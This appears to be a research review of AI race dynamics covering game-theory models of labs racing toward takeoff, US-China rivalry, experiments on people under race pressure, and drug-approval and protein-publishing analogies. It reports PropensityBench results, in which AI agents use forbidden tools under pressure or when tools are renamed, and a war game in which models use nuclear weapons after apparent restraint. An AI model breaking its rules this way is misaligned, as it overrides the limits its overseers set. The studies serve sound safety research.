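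Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a firm sees its rival's models only when the rival deploys them, after a delay. If the delay is six months and safety rises at half of full speed, a firm that secretly races gains the equivalent of three months of full-speed work before its rival notices. It keeps this lead even if the rival then races too. When the hazard is intermediate and has a low enough ceiling, the firms can sustain pacing only if the delay is below a critical length. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators such as METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, could shorten the delay by following companies' internal progress.

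In Fudenberg and Koh's model (*Racing to Ruin*, 2026), hidden capabilities make restraint harder, whereas Armstrong and colleagues found that knowledge of capabilities makes a race more dangerous. The results differ because the developers learn different things at different times. Armstrong's teams learn how capable everyone is and then choose their precautions once, so they can use the information only to decide how much safety to give up. Fudenberg and Koh's firms learn what their rivals are doing while they can still respond, which deters each from speeding up because the other will see it and do the same. Fudenberg and Koh note that Armstrong's race is static, so questions about observing rivals and coordinating over time don't arise in it.

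In practice, the same test result may show both whether a company is keeping an agreement and how close it is to its rivals. An inspector who confirmed that each company was within the agreed limit, but didn't publish its exact position, might preserve much of the deterrent against breaking the agreement while revealing less about who is close behind. Neither paper models such an inspector.

Faster detection can also backfire. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that stops can't start again, and each firm suspects that its rival may be of a type that never stops. If trust is low, the firms always race until disaster. At intermediate trust they may stop immediately, but better monitoring can at first rule this out, because each firm then loses little by waiting until it has seen the other stop. Immediate stopping becomes possible again only when detection is even faster.

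### How much of the haste comes from the prize?

Gan quantifies the race by adding rivals to his takeoff model. Three labs each permanently set the share of compute they spend on capability research. Each accounts for a third of the industry's hazard, and a catastrophe at any of them ruins all three. If there is no catastrophe, one lab wins a commercial prize, and arriving early improves its chances. A lab that arrives a year before two rivals who are level with each other has a 55 percent chance of winning, compared with 33 percent if all three arrive together.

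Under a common rule, the labs jointly accept another month of delay if it reduces cumulative hazard by more than r, their monthly discount rate of 0.25 percent. A racing lab accepts the month only if the reduction is greater than

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where N is the number of labs, κ measures how much a head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's final value. The discount rate is multiplied by N because each lab counts only a third of the hazard that its speed adds. The other term is the value of the winning chances that a lab takes from its rivals by arriving earlier. With Gan's numbers, discounting contributes 0.25 percent, the uncounted hazard 0.5 percent and the contest 7.5 percent. A racing lab therefore needs a month of delay to be about 33 times as valuable as the labs would require under a common rule.

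| | Research share of compute | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Contest remains, but each lab counts all the hazard it adds | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| No contest, but each lab counts a third of the hazard it adds | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

A common rule lowers the probability of catastrophe by 69 percentage points, from 75 to 6 percent. It removes two causes of excess speed, the contest between labs and each lab's failure to count all the hazard it adds. The share of the reduction that comes from ending the contest depends on which cause is removed first. Ending the contest first lowers the probability from 75 to 12 percent, which is 91 percent of the total reduction. If the labs first start counting all the hazard they add, the probability falls to 33 percent, and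 ending the contest afterwards provides only 39 percent of the total. The order matters because the two causes multiply each other. A lab that counts a third of the hazard behaves as if every reason for speed, including the prize, were three times as strong. Removing either cause therefore weakens the other, so the one removed first appears to matter more.

Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for about 65 percent of the reduction and the shared hazard for 35 percent. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, the contest's average share falls to 44 percent. Citing the 91 percent figure as the share of AI risk that competition causes would therefore be a mistake.

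Gan also had no measurement of how much a head start is worth. He chose κ so that racing labs would spend exactly 50 percent of their compute on research. The model therefore can't confirm that real labs race because of a prize. It does show that discounting and shared hazard are too weak to explain such fast development if a month of delay is as valuable as he assumes.

The 69-month takeoff should be interpreted with similar caution. That pace best serves the labs' joint interests if each year of waiting reduces their payoff by only about 3 percent. The calculation leaves out revenue from customers before the takeoff ends and the benefits of AI to everyone else. If a common rule could delay arrival by at most 12 months, the probability of catastrophe under the best such rule would still be 47 percent. More than half of the fall in that probability from 75 to 6 percent therefore depends on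 a delay of several years, which governments and investors might not tolerate.

In Gan's model, as in Bueno de Mesquita's, labs hurry more when they have more competitors. With two labs, each spends 11 percent of its compute on research and the probability of catastrophe is 53 percent. With four, each spends the maximum of 95 percent and the probability is 81 percent. But Gan's labs can't change course when they see what a rival does, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's labs can, which makes pacing possible in their model. Labs facing a danger as great as the one Gan assumes might find it in their interest to slow down without a rule if they could watch each other closely.

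### One lab's restraint, open publication and audits

In Gan's model, the risk of catastrophe falls much less when only one lab slows down than when all three do. If one lab cuts its research share to the 0.06 percent that the common rule would require, its two rivals cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent. This lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 57 percent, a reduction about 27 percent as large as the same limit would achieve if it applied to all three labs.

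Even this may overstate the influence of a good example. By Gan's formula, the probability would have fallen to 61 percent even if the rivals had not slowed at all, because one of three sources of danger had become much safer. The rivals' response lowers it by only about four more points. How the rivals respond also depends on the size of the prize. When the prize is small compared with the rest of a lab's value, a little restraint by one lab makes the others speed up. This result is less hopeful than that of Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors, in whose model a firm that credibly commits to going slowly can lead its competitors to slow down too. In Gan's model, however, a voluntary pledge by all three labs would not last, because each would gain by breaking it.

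In theory, open publication removes the incentive to race. If every lab publishes its capability findings immediately, all of them work from the same frontier and none can get ahead. A lab that does more research brings the whole industry's arrival date forward and raises the whole industry's hazard by the same proportion, so it weighs earlier arrival against greater hazard as the industry would. The labs then slow to the pace they would follow under a common rule.

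Publication is likely to work less well in practice than in the model. A lab that delays publishing keeps its head start until it publishes, and a lab that keeps some research private has a reason to race in private. Published findings also reach foreign rivals, which the model leaves out. The model covers only loss of control, so it doesn't count the harm people could do on purpose using the published research.

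Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026 on safety controls and audits. The Accord doesn't limit speed, so each lab still gains as much by going faster, and the race doesn't slow. The audits could still reduce risk if they led labs to do more safety research. If every lab raised safety research from 5 to 25 percent of its compute, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 percent. The labs would offset part of the benefit by raising their capability research to 75 percent, the most they could then allocate. Under a common rule on speed, the same safety effort would lower the probability to 4.1 percent.

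Gan's result is a good reason to doubt that audits will slow development, but it doesn't show that they are useless. A fall of 21 percentage points would still be very valuable, and the model leaves out other things auditors might do, such as finding that a particular system is dangerous and persuading the company to withdraw it.

### Is there a finish line?

All these models assume a reward for being ahead. Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that this reward is much smaller than people think. Unlike the space race, which ended when somebody reached the moon, competition in AI has no endpoint. AI products show few network effects, in which a product becomes more useful as more people use it, so an early leader can't easily keep its customers. Many users also care as much about cost and reliability as about having the most capable model.

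They add that knowledge spreads between developers. Google published the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, its first model built to reason at length before answering, without explaining much about how it worked. But the release showed competitors that the approach was worth pursuing, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, four months later. Companies also train their models on the outputs of better ones. Anthropic reported that three Chinese developers had collected more than 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. A leader that speeds up may therefore speed up its rivals too.

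If Arbel and Tokson are right, the race should be weaker than the models suggest. In Gan's model, when the effect of a head start on a lab's odds is halved, the labs cut research from 50 to 8 percent of their compute, the takeoff stretches to 29 months and the probability of catastrophe falls to 49 percent. Leaks also resemble a slow, involuntary form of open publication, and open publication removes the incentive to race in his model. But Choi and colleagues found that firms are more likely to deploy AI prematurely when their technologies are more closely correlated, and copying could well increase that correlation.

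But developers race because of what they believe about the prize, so a company that wrongly expects a permanent lead will hurry just as much as one that is right. Arbel and Tokson accept this, and warn that talk of a race can bring one about because each country treats the other's investment as a threat. Their argument gives developers a reason to stop racing, but it doesn't show that they aren't racing now.

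The argument is also weaker for recursive self-improvement. Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that an AI able to improve itself could turn a small lead into a lasting one, but they expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to let competitors catch up. They may be right in the long run, but in Gan's scenario half of the capability gains come in the last three months, so a rival three months behind would be only halfway when the leader finished. DeepSeek was further behind OpenAI than that. A short lead could therefore matter much more during a takeoff than while progress is steady, which gives a company that expects a takeoff a reason to protect even a short lead before it begins.

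Liability and reputation could give companies a reason to be careful even in a race. Arbel and Tokson think that, without the pressure of a national race, developers would take time to test their systems, if only to avoid being sued. This is plausible for common faults that customers notice and courts can attribute to a company, but much less plausible for catastrophes. Nobody could sue a company after human extinction, and because a company can't pay out more than it owns, it has little more to fear from a disaster costing a trillion dollars than from one that just bankrupts it.

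*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that many companies probably see falling behind competitors as a greater threat to their survival than liability for disasters, which are rare and uncertain. It proposes requiring developers to carry insurance against catastrophe. Insurers would then demand a minimum level of safety from every customer, and they don't lose a race by asking for more testing. This would act as a common safety rule, but it would limit speed only if insurers treated haste as a risk.

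### Rivalry between states

A government can impose a common rule on the companies in its own country, but no regulator has authority over both the United States and China. A rule that binds only American companies is like restraint by a single lab, because foreign developers can carry on. A model from RAND, an American research organisation, suggests that incentives will keep favouring acceleration until countries can coordinate based on a shared understanding of the global risks.

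*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) rejects the view, common among supporters of racing, that countries face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing whatever the other does. It argues that racing makes the other side more likely to race, may bring smaller benefits than supporters believe, and sacrifices safety. The disagreement matters because a country in a prisoner's dilemma would race even if it were sure its rival would hold back. If each country would prefer to hold back as long as the other did, as in the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model, reassurance could be enough to prevent a race.

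In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) judge that China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence. If so, an American attempt to win could prompt China to start racing. They list three dangers of such a race: the other side might win, the race might cause a war, and both countries might lose control of AI.

Hostility between rivals may matter as much as their capability. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models countries that decide whether to deploy a technology before they have learned how to make it safe. If the rivalry is only moderately hostile, or the trailing country isn't very capable, the trailing country doesn't use the risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. This fits Armstrong's result that lower enmity makes a race safer, and it suggests that better relations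 could reduce the danger even without an AI treaty.

Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. Pacing would then depend on each country being able to notice when the other sped up and respond by speeding up too. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that tests of its capabilities are imprecise, so cheating might go unnoticed for a long time. Espionage could reveal cheating sooner, but stolen models would also help the country that stole them catch up.

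In Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Sarah Kreps argues instead that the main danger between states is the long, ambiguous period before AGI, when neither side knows who is ahead, and that faster development could make their relations more stable by shortening it. Such uncertainty could cause a war through miscalculation. But faster development would also leave both countries less time to learn how to control the systems they were building, and better monitoring could reduce the uncertainty without taking away that time.

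## Experiments on people and AI agents under race or time pressure

The race models assume that developers take more risks when they have rivals. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested this in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* by pairing up strangers online and asking each to play a company competing to develop a technology.

### A race between two players

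In each round, both players choose between Safe and Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moves a player forward one step and Unsafe 1.5 steps. Players also earn points each round. Each gets 1 point if both choose Safe and 2 points if both choose Unsafe. If they choose differently, the Unsafe player gets 2.4 points and the Safe player 0.6. From the fifth round on, each round has a 20 percent chance of being the last, so the average race lasts nine rounds. Whoever has gone further at the end wins 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

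Only a player who wins or ties faces any danger. Such a player may suffer a setback that wipes out everything they earned in the race, with a probability of

setback probability = maximum risk × share of rounds in which the player chose Unsafe

The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. With a maximum of 90 percent, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in a third of the rounds would have a 30 percent chance of losing everything.

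At the two higher risk levels, these rules create a dilemma. In a nine-round race, two players who always choose Safe tie and earn 59 points each. Two players who always choose Unsafe also tie, but each can expect about 61 points if the maximum risk is 10 percent, 27 if it is 60 percent and 7 if it is 90 percent. But as in the race that Armstrong and colleagues modelled, the smallest lead is enough to win, so a player can beat a rival who always chooses Safe with a single Unsafe move. Even at the highest risk level, that move carries only a 10 percent chance of a setback and raises the player's expected earnings from 59 to about 99 points.

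Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han publicly registered their hypotheses. They expected players to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent. They also expected a player's general attitude to risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict how often that player chose Unsafe. The data supported neither hypothesis. In the main sample of 338 people, players chose Unsafe 55.8 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 60 percent and 56.4 percent when it was 90 percent. The similarity is surprising because raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 percent cuts the expected earnings of two players who always choose Unsafe by about three quarters.

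The researchers added the 10 percent group after seeing that people weren't behaving as the original model had predicted. Players in this group chose Unsafe 64.0 percent of the time, significantly more than in either of the other groups. (One caption in the paper states the reverse, but the averages and test statistics support this result.) So players may respond to risk when the difference is large enough. However, the researchers recruited the three groups in different months, and South Africans made up 69 percent of the 10 percent group but only 23 percent of the 60 percent group. Once the analysis adjusted for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, the differences between risk levels were no longer significant.

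### How players responded to their rivals

After finding support for neither hypothesis, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in the 2,888 decisions that players made after the first round. The clearest was that players tended to choose Unsafe after their rival had done so. In the fullest version of the analysis, a rival's Unsafe move multiplied the odds of an Unsafe choice by about 1.8 (a log-odds increase of 0.607) for players who had just chosen Safe themselves and were at an average position in the race. For such a player, an even chance of choosing Unsafe would rise to about 65 percent.

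This result is credible partly because it fits a large body of research on repeated games, in which people commonly copy the other player's last move. But it is weaker in the preregistered statistical model, where a rival's Unsafe move multiplies the odds by only about 1.3 and the result narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.057). One likely reason is that this model allows some pairs to be riskier than others throughout the race. If two players provoke each other early and then keep choosing Unsafe, the model may treat them as a risky pair and give little weight to the provocation.

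The evidence for the claim in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe development, is much weaker. When the analysis includes each player's first move, being one step further ahead lowers the log-odds of choosing Unsafe by 0.296, which is barely significant (p = 0.048). When it leaves out the first move, the estimate is 0.238 and not significant (p = 0.113). Moreover, both figures apply only when both players chose Safe in the previous round. Adding up the coefficients from the fullest analysis gives the other cases:

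| Moves in the previous round | Change in the odds of choosing Unsafe for each extra step ahead |
|---|---|
| Both players chose Safe | −26% |
| Player chose Safe, rival chose Unsafe | −8% |
| Player chose Unsafe, rival chose Safe | +19% |
| Both players chose Unsafe | +23% |

After choosing Unsafe, players who were further ahead were, if anything, more likely to choose it again. Players were in this situation more often than not, because they chose Unsafe 58 percent of the time. When the researchers estimated a single effect of race position across all situations, being ahead was associated with slightly more Unsafe play, but the effect was not statistically significant.

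Falling behind could still affect risk-taking more than these numbers show. People who like taking risks tend to get ahead by doing so, which could hide a tendency for others to become reckless when they are losing. Including the first move in the analysis only partly corrects for this. A better test would give randomly chosen players a head start. Earlier contest experiments, which Fernández Domingos and Han review, often found that people took more risks when they were unlikely to win. That makes it plausible that falling behind leads to recklessness, though their own experiment adds little evidence for it.

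Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that their main findings are exploratory and that one round's choice may not have caused the next. They also note that they did not vary the competition. Every player had a rival and a prize, and Unsafe paid better in each round anyway, so the results don't show how much of the Unsafe play was due to the race. The experiment lacked a comparison group of players developing the same technology alone.

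To explain the behaviour, the researchers built an evolutionary model in which players imitate more successful strategies. Always choosing Unsafe did best at 10 percent risk. At 60 percent, it was better to open with Unsafe and then copy the rival, and at 90 percent to open with Safe and then copy. The model fitted the real players best when success had very little influence on which strategies spread, so much of the simulated behaviour was random. The model therefore shows that copying can sustain Unsafe play, but it is only weak evidence that copying did so in the experiment.

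Players in this race also endangered only themselves, and they could avoid the danger by always choosing Safe. In Gan's model the danger is shared, so players don't bear all the risk they create and can't avoid danger just by acting safely themselves. The experiment may therefore understate the temptation to take risks, although some people might be more careful if a setback would also hurt someone else.

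### People in a hurry

The players had two minutes for each decision, so the experiment tested the effects of rivalry rather than time pressure. Psychologists have studied time pressure for much longer, and one of their most reliable findings is that people make more mistakes when they have to respond faster (the speed-accuracy trade-off). This is a good reason to expect rushed safety testers to miss more faults.

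Claims that haste changes how people treat each other have held up less well. In 2012, David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak reported that people gave more money to a shared fund when they had to decide within ten seconds than when they had to wait at least that long. In 2017, 21 laboratories repeated one of their experiments. Across all participants, those told to hurry gave less than those told to wait, by under half a percentage point.

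About two thirds of the people told to hurry missed the time limit. When the laboratories counted only people who obeyed the instructions, as the original researchers had, the hurried group gave about 10 percentage points more. But people who manage to decide within ten seconds may differ from people who don't, so this comparison no longer isolates the effect of hurrying. A comparison between AI companies that meet tight deadlines and companies that miss them would have the same problem.

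The case that short deadlines make AI less safe by causing errors is therefore stronger than the case that they do so by changing people's motives. Engineers who have a week to test a model will probably find fewer of its faults than engineers who have a month, but that doesn't mean the shorter deadline makes them care less about safety.

### AI agents and forbidden tools

An AI agent is a language model that can use software tools to carry out a task. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents that normally follow safety rules will break them under pressure. Each agent receives a job in a simulated workplace and two tools that can supposedly complete it, one safe and one dangerous. The dangerous tool might, for example, give the agent access to a restricted system. The agent's instructions forbid using this tool and describe the harm it would cause. Both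 tools are simulated, so using them has no real effect.

The safe tool returns an error every time, and the agent learns that the fault lies in the system behind the tool, not in its own actions. The agent then receives up to twelve messages from increasingly senior people, who put it under increasing pressure to finish. In the time-pressure version, the deadline shrinks from more than six months to less than an hour, and the consequences of delay get worse. Other versions involve financial losses, scarce computing resources, threats to replace the agent, offers of greater power, or hints that nobody is watching. An agent fails if it uses the forbidden tool even once.

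Sehwag and colleagues wrote 979 scenarios involving cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and AI systems that spread copies of themselves. With six kinds of pressure, this made 5,874 tasks. They tested twelve models and also repeated the tasks after giving the forbidden tool a harmless-sounding name. These are the failure rates for five of the models and the average for all twelve:

| Model | Before any pressure | After all the pressure messages | After all the messages, with a harmless tool name |
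|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 40.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 47.1% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 61.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 78.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | 84.3% |
| Average of all twelve | 18.6% | 46.9% | 64.2% |

Agents failed about as often under time pressure (46.4 percent on average) as under the other five kinds of pressure (42.8 to 49.0 percent). The benchmark is therefore evidence that agents break rules when someone pushes them to finish a task, but not that time pressure is especially dangerous.

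The rise from 18.6 to 46.9 percent probably overstates the effect of the pressure. By the end, the safe tool had failed repeatedly and an agent had had up to 156 turns to use the forbidden one, compared with 12 before the first message. Some agents might eventually have used it without any pressure. More than half of the failures by o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 came before the second of the twelve messages, while the pressure was still at its mildest. GPT-4o, by contrast, failed at about the sixth message on average, and it made more than 90 percent of its forbidden calls immediately after a new message. Researchers could separate the effect of pressure from that of repeated errors and extra turns by giving another group of agents the same errors and number of turns, but only neutral reminders.

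When Sehwag and colleagues asked the models directly whether they were allowed to use the forbidden tools, more than 99 percent of the answers were no, so ignorance of the rules does not explain the agents' failures. Giving a tool a harmless name still led to many more failures, even though the instructions continued to name the tool and describe the harm. For o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, this change added more failures than all twelve pressure messages had. A company that tests its agents only with obviously dangerous tools could therefore badly underestimate how often they will break rules at work.

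The more capable models were no safer, as the correlation between failure rate and a popular measure of general ability was only about 0.10 across the twelve models. That sample is too small to establish a rule, but the result does not support the hope that agents will become more dependable under pressure simply by becoming more capable. The failure rates are out of date because developers have since released several newer generations of models.

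### Nuclear crises with a deadline

A deadline can also matter because it is a player's last chance to avoid defeat. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. On each turn, both leaders announced what they intended to do and then secretly chose one of 30 actions, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action didn't have to match the announcement. The side that acted more aggressively gained territory, and a large enough lead ended the game.

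Payne ran 21 games. Nine were open-ended and could last up to 40 turns. The other twelve had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, at which point the side with more territory won. Payne scored each action on a scale from −95 for surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war, with the first battlefield use of a nuclear weapon at 450. The models saw descriptions of the actions but not the scores.

| Model | Wins and losses, open-ended | Wins and losses, with deadline | Average action score, open-ended | Average action score, with deadline |
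|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 | 78 | 200 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 | 187 | 198 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 | 183 | 180 |

GPT-5.2 used battlefield nuclear weapons in one of its six appearances in open-ended games and in all eight of its appearances in games with a deadline, counting both sides when it played itself. In one contest over mineral rights, it was behind on the final turn, wrote that "there is no future turn to recover", launched a limited nuclear strike and won. The other two models hardly changed their average level of aggression, so the deadline effect in this experiment comes largely from one model in a small number of games.

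GPT-5.2 also reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times through a simulated accident. The simulation sometimes made a nuclear action more severe at random, and this turned two lesser attacks or threats into all-out war. Only Gemini 3 Flash chose all-out war, also in a game with a deadline.

The deadline may not be the whole explanation, because Payne used different stories for the games with and without deadlines. The open-ended games concerned alliances and the rise of a new power. In one game with a deadline, the leaders were told that whoever struck first would probably survive, and in another they faced the overthrow of their government. A model might well become more aggressive after reading these stories, even with unlimited time. GPT-5.2 also used nuclear weapons in the deadline games about minerals and a disputed territory, where the stories were less extreme. But the minerals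 game still had high stakes, because the winner took all the minerals. Payne acknowledges that the design can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story. Running the same story with and without a deadline would separate them.

If the deadline was responsible, it probably worked by removing the chance to recover later. The models had no less opportunity to think on each turn. But a player that is losing on the final turn has nothing to gain by waiting, whereas in an open-ended game it could hold back and hope to recover. This resembles Han and colleagues' finding that ignoring safety is advantageous in short races. A company that believed it had one last chance to catch up before a rival's lead became permanent might reason the same way, even if it had plenty of time for testing.

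The deadline also made GPT-5.2 hard to predict. Because it had held back earlier, rival models predicted further restraint, sometimes until the turn on which it defeated them. Payne concludes that developers should test models both with and without deadlines, because a model that looks restrained in one setting may be aggressive in another. Claude Sonnet 4 also behaved differently across settings. It was among the most careful models in the tests by Sehwag and colleagues, but it used battlefield nuclear weapons in 86 percent of its games in Payne's simulation.

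These games are not a reliable forecast of how governments would behave. At least one side used battlefield nuclear weapons in 95 percent of them, and no model ever made a concession, whereas real leaders have not used nuclear weapons in war since 1945. The games also rewarded aggression with territory and put no real lives at risk.

### From experiments to companies and governments

The experiments on AI agents may apply more directly to AI companies than the experiment on people does. Companies give real work, including work on developing new models, to the same kind of agents that Sehwag and colleagues tested. A company in a hurry may pass its deadlines on to its agents and leave them with safe procedures that are slow or broken. If the agents then take forbidden shortcuts, haste would reduce safety in a way that the race models leave out. The company could prevent this by making the forbidden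 actions impossible, for example by withholding the tools they require.

The participants in the race experiment are a much poorer substitute for a company's leaders. They played anonymously for a few pounds and couldn't talk to each other. At a company, engineers, lawyers, executives and sometimes a board take part in the decision to release a model, and they may restrain one another or encourage one another to take risks. Companies can also negotiate, make public commitments and lobby for rules that bind their rivals.

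The experiment raises doubt about whether rivals who can watch each other will slow down together, a hope that Fudenberg and Koh's model supports. Each player could see the rival's last choice, position and accumulated risk, and most choices were still Unsafe. But the races were short and a single Unsafe move could win the prize, so the threat of a response was a weak deterrent. Fernández Domingos and Han suggest testing longer races in which players can commit to safety, monitor each other or agree to slow down.

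None of these experiments measured whether people build a less safe product when they build it faster. Researchers could ask teams to write real software, randomly give some of them a rival or a shorter schedule, and count the faults left at the end. They could also let some teams study the faults in an early version before starting the next, to test whether extra time produces the safety knowledge that the case for slowing down depends on.

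## Drug approval and scientific publishing: what deadlines and rivalry did to quality

Two fields outside AI come closer to such a test, because people in them did real work at different speeds and others later measured its quality. American drug reviewers have worked to deadlines since the 1990s, and biologists often race each other to publish protein structures.

### Deadlines for drug reviewers

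The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve a new drug before a company can sell it. In the two decades before 1992, its reviewers had no time limit, and patients' groups and drug companies complained that they were too slow. Congress responded with the Prescription Drug User Fee Act. Companies would pay fees so that the agency could hire more reviewers, and in return the agency would aim to complete nine out of ten reviews on time. The deadline was six months for drugs that significantly improved on existing treatments and twelve months for other drugs. A 1997 law shortened the twelve-month deadline to ten months.

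No law forces the FDA to meet these deadlines, but Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2011) explain in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* that the agency could lose tens of millions of dollars in fees if it missed too many. Once a deadline had passed, the drug no longer counted towards the annual target, so reviewers had much less reason to hurry.

Carpenter and colleagues examined 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008 to see whether the deadlines changed reviewers' behaviour. They estimated the chance that the FDA would approve a drug in a given month if it hadn't already done so. For drugs with a six-month deadline, this chance was about eight times as high in the sixth month as in the fourth, and it fell nearly twelvefold by the eighth. Before the deadlines existed, approval had been less likely in the sixth month than in the fourth or eighth. For ordinary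 drugs, approvals bunched in the twelfth month while the deadline was twelve months and in the tenth month after it changed to ten. The bunching moved with the deadline, so the deadline almost certainly caused it.

It is harder to show that the bunched approvals were worse. In March 2008, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn published a comparison of drugs approved shortly before a deadline with drugs approved at other times. They reported that 14 percent of the drugs approved near a deadline later left the market for safety reasons or received a "black-box" warning, a prominent safety warning on the label, compared with 3 percent of the others.

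The FDA found mistakes in the data. Carpenter admitted leaving out four or five black-box warnings, but said the agency's own records had missed many too. According to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, the corrected rates for approvals between 1993 and 2005 were 15 percent of 88 drugs approved near a deadline (about 13 drugs) and 5 percent of 226 others (about 11). With so few cases, adding a handful of missing warnings was enough to reduce the ratio between the two rates from nearly five to three. The remaining gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

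However, the drugs approved near a deadline may have been riskier to begin with. A reviewer who sees no problems with a drug can approve it early, while one who has doubts will probably use all the time available, so more of the doubtful drugs would be approved just before the deadline even if nobody rushed. The 2011 study tried to rule this out by adjusting for the disease each drug treated, how new the treatment was and how experienced the company was. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline still had 3.3 times the odds of a new black-box warning and 6.9 times the odds of a safety withdrawal. A further comparison, with drugs approved at the same point in their reviews before deadlines existed, gave a similar result. But without a deadline, reviewers could study a doubtful drug for as long as they liked, so the earlier drugs may not have been comparable.

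In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli reanalysed the 2011 results. They argued that the study had omitted obvious differences between the drugs and contained clear data errors. After they corrected both, the link between deadlines and safety problems was neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli was an FDA economist, so he had an interest in defending the agency's reviews, just as Carpenter had an interest in defending his finding. There is strong evidence that deadlines bunch approvals together, but only suggestive evidence that this made drugs less safe.

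Even if Carpenter is right, his studies concern only the last-minute rush before a deadline, which can happen however long the review is. Neither study compared fast reviews with slow ones. A drug approved in the fourth month was in the comparison group, while one approved in the twelfth month could count as rushed. Carpenter and colleagues suspect that the damage occurs in the final stage, when reviewers have too little time to discuss a drug's warnings and how to manage its risks. An AI company could make the same mistake if it completed all its planned tests but left only two days to decide what to do about the results. A longer testing window would help only if the company used some of the extra time for that decision.

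### What patients gained from faster approval

The average FDA drug review fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. Patients could therefore get new drugs more than a year sooner. The Mercatus Center, a research centre that generally favours free markets, points out that strict review can deprive patients of helpful treatments now and lead companies to develop fewer new drugs.

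The economist Tomas Philipson and his co-authors estimated that the user-fee programme saved more years of life by getting drugs to patients sooner than it lost through unsafe drugs. To be cautious, they attributed to the programme all the harm from drugs submitted under it that were later withdrawn for safety reasons. This probably overstates the harm from those drugs, but it leaves out harm from drugs that stayed on sale with stronger warnings.

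Philipson and Carpenter could both be right. If the drugs approved near a deadline had been as safe as the others, about nine fewer of the 314 drugs in the corrected data would have had a severe problem. Patients who needed the other 305 would still have gained from getting them earlier. Nine dangerous drugs can do a lot of damage if millions of people take them. Carpenter and colleagues associate the safety problems in their data with tens of thousands of additional hospitalisations, adverse reactions and deaths, but they accept that the deadlines may have done more good than harm.

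The two lines of research also evaluate different things. Philipson's estimate covers the whole programme, which set deadlines and also paid for more reviewers. The FDA's drug centre had 1,041 employees in 1981 and 2,395 in 2005. If the extra staff produced much of the gain in speed, the agency could have kept that gain while letting reviewers miss a deadline when they had doubts. The FDA began applying its deadlines less strictly in 2008. An AI company that doubles its testing staff might likewise be able to release a model sooner without testing it less.

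Philipson's kind of calculation suits AI products whose faults resemble the side effects of drugs. If a medical chatbot helps most of its users but occasionally gives bad advice, its developer can estimate both effects, and a quick release might well save lives overall. The developer can also correct the fault once users reveal it, much as the FDA can add a warning or remove a drug from sale. Such corrections can be slow even when a regulator can require them. A 2007 law gave the FDA more authority over drugs already on the market, but a review of 560 drugs found no change in the overall time to the first safety action, according to AJMC's *Postmarket Drug Safety Timelines Largely Unchanged After FDA Amendments Act*.

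The calculation is much less useful for a permanent loss of human control over AI, which has no past cases to count. The drug studies therefore don't show whether the benefits of fast AI development outweigh that risk.

### Racing to publish protein structures

Unlike FDA reviewers, who have a deadline but no rivals, scientists often compete to publish first and have no fixed deadline. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, examined how this competition affects research on proteins, whose shapes biologists need to know to understand diseases and design drugs. To find a protein's shape, a team usually grows a crystal of it, fires X-rays at the crystal and adjusts a model of the structure until it fits the resulting pattern. Spending more time on the crystal or the model can produce a more accurate structure, but it also gives another team more time to publish first.

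Scientists deposit their structures in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which provides unusually good measures of both speed and quality. Hill and Stein measured speed by the time between collecting the X-ray data and depositing the structure. This leaves out the time spent growing the crystal, which can be the longest step. They combined three measures of quality:

- how much detail the X-ray data show
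- how well the model fits data that the team set aside for checking
- how many of the angles in the protein's chain are physically implausible

The archive calculates or verifies all three, so a team can't exaggerate them. Hill and Stein counted a structure as part of a race if a second team had already deposited a nearly identical protein when the first team's structure became public.

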